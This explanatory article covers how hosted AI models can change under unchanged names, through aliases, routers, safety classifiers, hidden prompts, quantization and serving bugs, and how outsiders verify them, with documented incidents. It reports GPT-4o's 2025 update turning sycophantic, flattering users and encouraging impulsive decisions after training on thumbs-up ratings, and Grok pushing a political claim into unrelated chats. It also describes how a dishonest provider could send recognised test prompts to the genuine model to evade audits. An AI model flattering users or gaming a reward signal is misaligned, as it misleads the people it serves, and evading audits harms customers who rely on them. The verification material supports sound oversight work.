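# How to tell whether a closed AI model has been changed: version names, retirement dates and verification methods

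## What can change behind the name of a hosted AI model?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. A customer's program uses an application programming interface (API) to send text to an endpoint (an internet address plus the name of a model) and receive text in return. These models are closed, meaning that the company never releases the model itself, so nobody outside the company can inspect the model that is answering. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, which anyone with enough hardware can run.

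The core of any such model is its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. Given a text, the model scores every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model with different weights is a different model. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints. A snapshot is a fixed version that they offer to customers under its own name.

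In practice, a name such as `claude-fable-5` or `gpt-6-astra` refers to a set of weights and the software around them, and the company can change much of this without changing the name. A measurement of the model made this month may therefore not hold next month.

### From the question to the answer

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, combines a user's question with a system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the user's text), descriptions of the tools the model may use, the conversation so far and any files involved. It sends all of this to the API as one request. Anthropic's chat apps have their own system prompt, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists for that model. A program that calls the API directly bypasses the app and its prompt, so a finding about the app may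 not hold for the API.

Some requests also pass through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface, ignored one of its settings for newer Claude models until June 22, 2026, when it began passing the setting on. A program that was already sending the setting could start getting different answers that day, even though neither its author nor Anthropic had changed anything.

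The provider uses the model ID, the exact string in the request, to select a snapshot. Some IDs are aliases, which the company can point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new targets for `chat-latest` on August 6, October 7 and November 24. An ID's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot.

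The request then goes to a router, software that decides which machine, and sometimes which model, handles it. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which the app could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Willison (2025) reproduced the statement, in which Turley said the switching happened message by message.

Safety classifiers can have the same effect. These are separate AI systems that look for misuse, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says they can decline a request before or while the main model answers. An API customer then gets a refusal by default, or an answer from another model if they have set one up. The `model` field of the response names the model that answered. The Claude apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged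 questions about biology went to Claude Opus 4.8. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they went to Opus 5. A user who asked Fable 5 the same flagged biology question a few months apart could therefore get answers from two different models, neither of them Fable 5. Evaluators have to watch for this too. The testing software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets a tester name fallback models, and one test run can then mix answers from several models.

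The provider may also insert a system prompt that the customer never sees. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through the API and getting the right one. The model's weights were fixed months earlier and could not contain that date, so something else had supplied it. Adding a custom system prompt did not replace the hidden one. For the later GPT-5.2, a developer posted a longer hidden text in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, with defaults for tone and a verbosity of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. This is a user's report, not OpenAI's own account. The inserted date alone means that a tester who sends identical requests on two days gives the model two different texts.

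The provider also has to choose a numerical precision for the model's weights. Quantization means storing them with fewer digits to save memory, so a weight of 0.7368 might become 0.75. Each change is tiny, but changing billions of weights produces a slightly different model. Hardware can also affect the output, even when the weights stay the same. Computers round as they add, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, and another chip or compiler may add in a different order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that rounding can change which one the user sees.

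The software then uses the model's scores to choose a token, and the main setting that controls this choice is temperature. The software divides each score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software always chooses the higher-scoring token. Some endpoints also return logprobs, the logarithms of these probabilities, which are far more informative than the text alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no logprobs, so its users can't hold the temperature constant or see the probabilities.

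Reasoning effort, the last setting, controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. A request that leaves it out gets the model's default. Anthropic's *Effort* lists the default as high for Claude Opus 5 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a researcher who switches from one to the other without setting effort changes both the model and the effort level. Setting the level explicitly does not always solve the problem, because Anthropic has recalibrated the levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the same level gives a different amount of thinking than on Sonnet 5.

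The serving stack is everything around a model's weights that affects its answers. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind a model ID fixed, but warns that the router, classifiers and sampling logic can change and cause minor differences in behavior. A silent change is one that the provider makes to the weights or the serving stack, under the same model name, without telling users at the time.

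### Same weights, same behavior, same configuration

Someone who asks whether a model has changed may be asking whether its weights are the same, whether its behavior is the same, or whether its whole configuration matches the one somebody described, and these questions can have different answers.

For weights the question has an exact answer, provided someone can get at the files. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For two words that differ by a single bit, the fingerprints begin like this:

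- `hello` gives `2cf24dba5fb0…`
- `Hello` gives `185f8db32271…`

Two parties can therefore check that they hold the same weights by comparing 64-character hashes, without sending the weights. But a hash doesn't show how similar two sets of weights are. Quantizing a model changes its hash completely, even if users would hardly notice the difference.

A model at ordinary temperatures can answer the same prompt in many ways, so two different answers don't show that its behavior has changed. Behavior is unchanged only if each answer comes up as often as before, for every prompt anyone cares about. The configuration includes the weights and the rest of the chain. The standard for it is a description, such as the methods section of a study or the developer's report on a release.

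An app can behave differently even when the weights of the model behind it have not changed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026, that capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, engineers removed the prompt's lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The weights stayed the same and the API was unaffected, but a study that reported only "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" would not identify which configuration it had used.

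Other cases split differently:

| Case | Same weights? | Same behavior? | Configuration as described? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as one underlying model with some safeguards lifted in Mythos | Yes | Effectively, in the more than 95% of Fable sessions where no classifier steps in | Yes, under two names |
| A host advertises full precision and serves a quantized copy | No | Nearly | No |
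| A developer moves an alias to a new snapshot | No | Probably not | Yes if the description names the alias, no if it names the old snapshot |

Tests for changed models do not all check for the same thing. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on behavior and defines an "honest provider" as one whose answers have the same probabilities as the advertised model's for every prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) formally tests whether the weights are equal at two moments. But its list of possible changes includes new system prompts and different graphics chips. Because either could also produce a positive result, such a result is good evidence that something changed but only weak evidence of what it was.

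### How much evidence a verifier needs

How to check for changes depends on who runs the model. If the provider documents its changes and labels its responses honestly, the verifier mostly needs to store the model ID, the settings and the `model` field with every answer, and check the changelog. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how two models handled images and told customers to rerun their evaluations. The remaining risk is that the provider makes a change it considers too small to document.

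A careless provider doesn't know what it has changed, or reroutes requests to another variant when servers are busy without telling anyone. Its records may be wrong even if it keeps them honestly, so the verifier can't rely on them alone and has to send the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers. Even a company that looks for a problem can miss it, as Anthropic did when its internal tests at first failed to reproduce the Claude Code complaints. Simple fixed prompts are enough, because a careless provider isn't trying to evade the test.

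A provider may also cut costs by secretly substituting a smaller model. Cai and colleagues give the example of a host that bills for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, but serves the 70B version, which has about a sixth as many weights. If the host sends only a share *r* of requests to the substitute, the probability of any given answer is (1 − *r*) times its probability under the genuine model plus *r* times its probability under the substitute. At *r* = 0.1, a batch of 200 answers contains about 20 from the wrong model, and none of them need look odd by itself. The provider's own statements are weak evidence in this case. The verifier needs larger samples and a test with a known rate of false alarms, because the result may amount to an accusation.

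A provider that sets out to deceive can defeat ordinary measurement by comparing incoming prompts with known benchmarks, then sending likely tests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The `model` field is only text that the provider writes, and asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. When Cai and colleagues instructed three other developers' models to claim to be Meta's LLaMA, identification by asking became much less accurate. A verifier can make test prompts look like everyday traffic, and I think this defense is underrated, because a provider that can't recognize the tests can't reliably route them to the genuine model. But the verifier must still assume that the provider treated the tests like everything else. Dropping that assumption takes evidence about the computation itself, such as remote attestation (a secure processor's signed statement of what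 it has loaded) or a cryptographic proof.

### When the weights are public but someone else runs them

Verification is easier when a model's weights can be downloaded. A verifier can hash the files, run them, and generate as many reference answers as a test requires. With a closed model, an outsider has no reference copy and can only compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones, as Chauvin and colleagues do. This can reveal a change since the first visit, but it cannot show that the endpoint was serving the advertised model then.

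But most people who use open-weight models rent them from a host, and the verifier's copy does not reveal how the host runs its own. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words, default system prompts and numerical precision, usually without documenting the choice. An auditor therefore has no single correct behavior to compare against, and has to ask whether *any* legitimate configuration of the advertised model could have produced the answers. The wider the range of legitimate configurations, the easier it is for a dishonest host to avoid detection.

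The researchers examined endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They classed 26 as plain and set ten aside because the hosts used very low precision, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the requested temperature. Their test checks for answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give at any temperature. They tried it on simulated batches of 200 requests at ordinary user settings, with an older Qwen model supplying a tenth of the answers. The test caught the substitution 69% of the time when the older model's answers came from one outside host, but never when they came from the developer's own platform.

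## How do developers name versions, and what do they promise to keep fixed?

An outsider selects a closed model by its ID and usually knows little else about it, so it matters what the developer means by that ID. Traditionally, a date in the ID suggested that the version was fixed. Most developers took `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` to refer to a single version and `gpt-5.5` to be a name that could be switched to another. But Anthropic dropped dates with its 4.6 generation, OpenAI's main models have not had them since GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and Google's stable models have none either. Whether an undated name can be switched to another version now depends on the company, and sometimes on the model's generation.

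### OpenAI

OpenAI's older scheme pairs a dated snapshot with a short alias. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, a request for `gpt-5.5` goes to `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, and customers can also request the dated name. The alias doesn't always point to the newest snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a table in which `gpt-4o` resolves to a snapshot from August 6, 2024, although OpenAI also accepts the ID of one from November 20 of that year. The thread began when a customer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated snapshot behind it. The reply was that `gpt-5-mini` is an alias for the dated model, so switching to it would not keep the old model available.

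GPT-5.6 broke with this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, which has no dated version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one ID, `gpt-6-astra`, which has no dated version either. The changelog's names for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra are also undated.

For both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says snapshots let customers lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent." GPT-5.5 customers can choose between a locked snapshot and an alias. Astra has only one name, `gpt-6-astra`, which locks the version only if OpenAI never changes the model behind it. The name is probably fixed, because OpenAI calls it a snapshot and has given later models new numbers. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol came out under its own ID a week after GPT-6 Sol. But Anthropic states outright that every updated version gets a new ID, and OpenAI's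 model descriptions don't include that rule.

They also don't define "consistent." In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights had not changed. In March it updated GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the model can process, to fix a bug. It told customers that some results might improve and that they needed to do nothing. It did not mention weights, though an encoder can have its own. OpenAI also kept the names of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna unchanged when it repaired their image handling in September. These fixes presumably made the models better, but a test with images could give different results before and after a fix, even though both sets of records would show the same ID.

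OpenAI's promise of a stable API also means that a program's requests will still work, but the model's answers may differ from one snapshot to the next. OpenAI classes such differences as backward-compatible changes, according to a copy of its API reference hosted by Apidog, which makes API software. In the same reference, OpenAI advises developers to pin a version and run their own tests.

OpenAI openly changes which model its "chat-latest" names point to, so that API customers can try the one currently running in ChatGPT. At first, each name was tied to one generation. The name described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat*, for example, pointed to whichever GPT-5.1 snapshot ChatGPT was using. In May 2026, OpenAI added a plain `chat-latest`, with no generation in the name. OpenAI warns in *Chat Latest* that it will regularly update the snapshot this name points to.

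OpenAI has also changed the rule for which model `chat-latest` points to. In June 2026, it was the latest model in ChatGPT's faster "Instant" line. In August, it became the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October OpenAI added Business and Enterprise customers. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot in its changelog, though the word means nearly the opposite elsewhere in its documentation. A researcher who used the name has to use the date of each request to work out which model answered.

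Product names are even less precise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a May 28 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, that made its answers easier to read and less reliant on bullet points. The name stayed the same, so a study that names only "GPT-5.5 Instant" doesn't identify a single model.

### Anthropic

Anthropic also once released two models under the same product name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Users could tell them apart only by their IDs, `claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620` and `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`. At the time, Anthropic also offered aliases ending in "-latest", which it typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. It recommended the dated IDs for any product that needed consistent behavior.

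Anthropic's models up to the 4.5 generation have a date in their IDs, as in `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`. On Anthropic's own API, they also have a shorter alias that points to the most recent snapshot with that version number. From 4.6 on, the short form is the full ID, as in `claude-opus-4-6`, `claude-opus-4-8` and `claude-opus-5`. Each of these IDs selects a single snapshot, and an updated model gets a new ID. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that they point to the newest version. A short name's spelling doesn't show whether it can later point to a different snapshot, so a reader of an old study needs to know when the convention changed.

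Anthropic makes the most explicit promise of the three. It says it does not update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing model ID. The promise excludes the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which also help determine an answer, and it is hard to tell exactly what is covered.

Anthropic does not define "configuration," which might cover a hidden system prompt or the default level of reasoning effort. The promise is also unclear about numerical precision. If Anthropic replaced the stored weights with a quantized copy, it would break the promise on any plain reading. But a provider can also keep the stored weights and do some of the arithmetic at lower precision, which could count as a change to infrastructure.

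The parts that Anthropic reserves the right to change can greatly affect a researcher's results. New sampling logic can alter how often each answer appears. A stricter classifier can turn an answer into a refusal, which could determine the outcome of a study measuring how often a model helps with dangerous requests. Anthropic expects the differences to be minor, but it sets no limit on their size and does not promise to announce each update.

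It also advises customers that if a stable ID starts behaving differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. This is probably true, but it means that customers can hardly ever show that the promise was broken, because an infrastructure update could explain any change in the answers without a change to the weights.

### Google

Google sorts its names into four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What Google commits to |
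|---|---|---|
| Stable | `gemini-3.5-flash` | It selects a specific model, and such models "usually don't change" |
| Preview | `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025` | At least two weeks' notice of deprecation |
| Latest | `gemini-flash-latest` | Two weeks' notice by email before the target changes |
| Experimental | `lyria-realtime-exp` | No stability, and availability may change |

Google says only that stable Gemini models "usually" don't change. It doesn't say what the exceptions are, whether customers would be told about them, or whether the statement covers just the weights or everything that affects an answer. For most purposes a stable Gemini name is probably as steady as an undated Claude name, but Google promises less than Anthropic does.

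A "latest" name can point to a stable, preview or experimental model, so it may move a customer from a finished product to a trial version. According to a copy of Google's release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026), `gemini-flash-latest` switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, the day that model came out. To give two weeks' notice, Google would have had to email customers about the switch before they could try the new model.

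Google's conventions have also changed over time. Apidog's *Google Gemini API* includes a copy of the 2025 release notes, which list `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, where a three-digit number marks the version. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*, written for cloud customers in the Gemini 2 period, describes "auto-updated aliases" that moved to each new stable version as it appeared. Preview names vary too, and `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` has no date.

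### A dated name that did not hold

In spring 2025 developers could request a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. On May 6 Google released a newer preview, 05-06, and began sending requests for the old name to the new model. Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the 03-25 version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)," and that developers didn't need to do anything to get the improvement.

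Google announced the redirect the same day, so it was not quite silent, as many developers called it. But the announcement came near the end of a blog post about coding performance, and Google gave no advance warning. Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, objected to a clearly dated ID suddenly leading to a new model. He had rushed out an update to his software to support the 05-06 name before he reached the announcement in the post.

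The change broke some programs. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a protest thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another posted the token counts from a failed request, with 8,920 in the prompt and 17,112 in total. The difference is 8,192, which the developer identified as the output limit. The new model seemed to be using up that limit on reasoning before it could finish an answer.

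The developer who started the thread conceded that Google's terms allowed it to change or remove preview models without notice, but argued that a date in a name implies a fixed snapshot regardless, because OpenAI and Anthropic had taught everyone to read names that way. Others replied that a preview was never a stable model and nobody should have relied on it. The critics are right that the date is a problem. If `03-25` can select a model from May, the label is worse than no date, because it gives people a reason not to check. But Google had not promised to follow the convention they were defending. After eight days, Google replied that it would take the feedback into account.

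It then seems to have happened again. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a customer complained that the 05-06 preview had become worse and now resembled the production model. A reply confirmed that requests for 05-06 were going to `gemini-2.5-pro`. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) say in *Gemini 2.5* that this stable model was the same as a third preview, dated 06-05, so anyone who still requested the May preview was getting the June one.

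An error message would have been safer than either redirect, because it stops the program instead of letting another model's answers get mixed into a set of results. One developer in the protest thread preferred an endpoint that goes offline to hours of working out why a program behaves differently. Google says that requests for a retired model on its cloud platform typically return a 404 error, the standard "not found" code.

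### The same model on other companies' clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to models through their cloud platforms, often under slightly different names:

| Model | Developer's own API | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022` | `anthropic.claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022-v2:0` | `claude-3-5-sonnet-v2@20241022` |
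| Claude Opus 4.6 | `claude-opus-4-6` | `anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1` | `claude-opus-4-6` |
| GPT-6 Astra | `gpt-6-astra` | `openai.gpt-6-astra` | – |

Bedrock names can also show where a request may run. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists `us.openai.gpt-6-astra` and `global.openai.gpt-6-astra` as well as the name without a prefix. The prefix shouldn't affect the weights, but it can affect which machines run the model. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft's Azure also sells GPT-6 Astra. Azure customers create their own deployment of a model and can give it any name, so the name in a request may not identify the model. A study that used Azure should report the model and version behind the deployment.

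Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change. Its current rules for model IDs show how the names correspond across platforms but don't repeat that promise. The older promise covered only the model. Each platform can have its own hardware, routing and filters, so identical weights could still give somewhat different answers.

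The Gemini redirect applied to the Gemini API, Google's service for individual developers. On Vertex AI, its platform for businesses, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` apparently still selected the March model. For a while, then, the same dated name gave different models on the two platforms, even though Google ran both.

### What a response reports about the model

Several developers noticed the Gemini redirect from the response's `model` field, which Google calls `modelVersion`. One requested 03-25 and got a response labeled 05-06. Anyone who stored this field with every response could have caught the switch on the first day.

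The field also showed that the redirect was incomplete. Google had offered the March model under a second, free name, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, but referred only to "03-25" in its announcement. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer reported on May 7 that requests to the free name still returned the March label.

But the provider writes the label, and nothing ties it to the weights. The provider's software may copy the name from the request or look it up in a table, and a mistake in that table would put the wrong name on a good answer. The label also doesn't distinguish versions that share a name, so `gpt-6-sol` covers the model both before and after its image repair. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a code meant to identify the serving setup, is also self-reported.

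A label that differs from the request is much better evidence than one that matches it. A provider has little reason to announce a substitution that didn't happen, so the 05-06 labels were convincing. An honest provider would return a matching label, but so would a careless or dishonest one.

Vertex AI's responses were still labeled as coming from the March model, but one developer in the *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* thread didn't rely on this because the dispute was about whether Google's labels could be trusted. Instead, the developer sent requests under different model names at temperature zero with a fixed seed (a number that makes the software's random choices repeatable), then compared the text, logprobs and token counts. On Vertex AI, the March and May previews gave completely different results, and the March preview and the free March version gave identical ones.

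The identical pair makes this more persuasive, because without it the differences between March and May might have come from rounding or other noise in the system. The evidence is still one user's report, and the developer didn't publish the prompts or say how many there were. The comparison can only show that Vertex AI was serving different models under the March and May names. To show that the model under the March name was the original, the developer would also have needed answers saved before May 6.

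## Which changes to hosted models have been documented?

The Gemini redirect showed up in the labels on responses, but most changes don't. The public learns the details only if the company publishes them. The best-documented cases therefore come mostly from companies that investigated their own products, and a company with no known incidents may just have published less. Researchers have also detected some changes by automatically monitoring endpoints.

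### New weights under the same name

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT. It had introduced the original on July 9 in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the company tuned the new version for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's Chat mode. ChatGPT's Work mode and the programming assistant Codex kept the original, so the name GPT-5.6 Sol now referred to two different models.

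OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), labels the two versions of Sol "July" and "August." It describes further training, which changes a model's weights, though it doesn't explicitly say that the weights differ. The scores are close where OpenAI tested both versions. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, July Sol scored 7.6% and August Sol 5.3%. On biology questions that could serve either peaceful or harmful purposes, the share of safe answers rose from 91.1% to 94.5%.

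OpenAI disclosed this change by publishing both documents on the day of the release. But ChatGPT users could not use a fixed ID to keep the earlier model, because the app offers only product names. API customers who requested `gpt-5.6-sol` presumably still got the July model, while those who requested `chat-latest` presumably got the August one, since OpenAI pointed that name to a new snapshot that day.

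The system card also has scores for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that Sol replaced in ChatGPT, before and after its updates in May and June. The scores give the share of answers that stayed within OpenAI's rules:

| Test | Original | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 |
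| Self-harm, single answer | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversation | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

On prompts about sexual content involving minors, the original GPT-5.5 Instant broke the rules in 17% of its answers, the May version in about 1% and the June version in 6%. A safety study that reported a result for "GPT-5.5 Instant" could therefore have been badly out of date within weeks, and later versions weren't always safer. The rates would be far lower in ordinary use, because OpenAI built these tests from cases its models had handled poorly. It also ran them without the separate safety systems that protect the live product, so changes to those systems can't explain the differences.

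Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each test, but it says which differences between June's GPT-5.5 Instant and August's Sol were statistically significant. The gap of 0.056 on sexual content was significant, while the gap of 0.037 on extremism wasn't. By that rough standard, the drop of 0.035 on hate could be noise, but the rise of 0.193 on gore almost certainly isn't.

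OpenAI compares each new model with the latest versions of its older models, and it warns that the older models' scores may differ from those it published at launch. Two system cards can therefore list different but correct scores for the same model name.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 comes closer to a silent change. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it rolled out a new version in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25 and didn't proactively announce it, because it expected the difference to be subtle. The new model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

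OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to how it trained the update. In training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Their results generally looked good, as did those of a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

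User feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, five days after the rollout began. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the explanation to April 29. OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) welcomed the second account after criticizing the first as "relatively thin." He also noted that ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o, which had received five major updates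 since launch. A developer who requested a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API was therefore probably unaffected. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, and did so for Sol in August 2026.

### Faults in the serving stack

A fixed model ID gives much less protection against faults in the systems that run the model. In August and September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse while customers kept requesting the same models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes each in detail.

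The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

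The bad answers also came in clusters, because the router tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. In a test with 200 independent requests during the worst hour, about 32 would have gone to the wrong servers. If the router treated the whole test as one continuing session, nearly all or none of them might have gone there. A researcher who repeated the test could then get a very different result without knowing why.

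Using a different cloud provider would have helped more than specifying a more exact model ID. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second bug began on August 25 with a faulty configuration on servers running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

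The third bug was harder to find. When Anthropic's software picks a token, it usually considers only the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%. To find them quickly across many chips, the software used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates. Under some conditions, it dropped the most likely token instead. Anthropic had found a related bug in December 2024, when the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and had added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the bug in the approximate method.

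Anthropic confirmed this bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The bug depended on factors such as which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The earlier fault is a particular problem for researchers who set the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers, because it broke the rule they were relying on. The repair also changed the output slightly, and Anthropic warned that tokens near the 99% cutoff might now fall on the other side of it.

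Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It published its account in mid-September, about six weeks after the first bug appeared. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the task right. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check this, but its account includes code and a small example that reproduces the third bug, which makes it more credible than a denial alone.

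### Changes to the app and its prompt

Three changes made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The last was a 100-word limit that Anthropic added to the product's system prompt in April. None of the changes affected the API.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the app appeared frozen. Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the app, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

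The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made a particular edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn from then on. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

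For the first of the three changes, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower performance at medium effort, and the company accepted the loss in exchange for speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) is therefore not quite right that internal testing caught none of the three. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. Staff were also using different builds from the public one, and two unrelated changes, one an internal experiment, made the bug hard to reproduce.

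Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first change, 28 days after the second and a week after the third. InfoQ cites a report in *Fortune* that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's initial response, which had implied that nothing was wrong.

A fixed model ID would not have helped Claude Code users, because the app was changing what it sent to the model. A researcher who called the API directly, with a fixed system prompt and an explicit effort level, would have avoided all three problems. Recording the Claude Code version would also have helped, because Anthropic shipped the last two fixes in numbered releases, 2.1.101 and 2.1.116.

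Users raised two other issues that Anthropic's account doesn't resolve. Some pointed out that Claude Code hands certain tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. Another reported that the system prompt still contained the instruction to be brief after Anthropic said it had removed that instruction. InfoQ treats the second report as confirmed, but it comes from a single Reddit user.

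Changes to instructions also caused two failures of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Early on May 14, 2025, someone altered Grok's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about a baseball player's salary. The behavior stopped within hours. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" late on May 15.

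Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to tighten its reviews, have a team watch for incidents around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company had already blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

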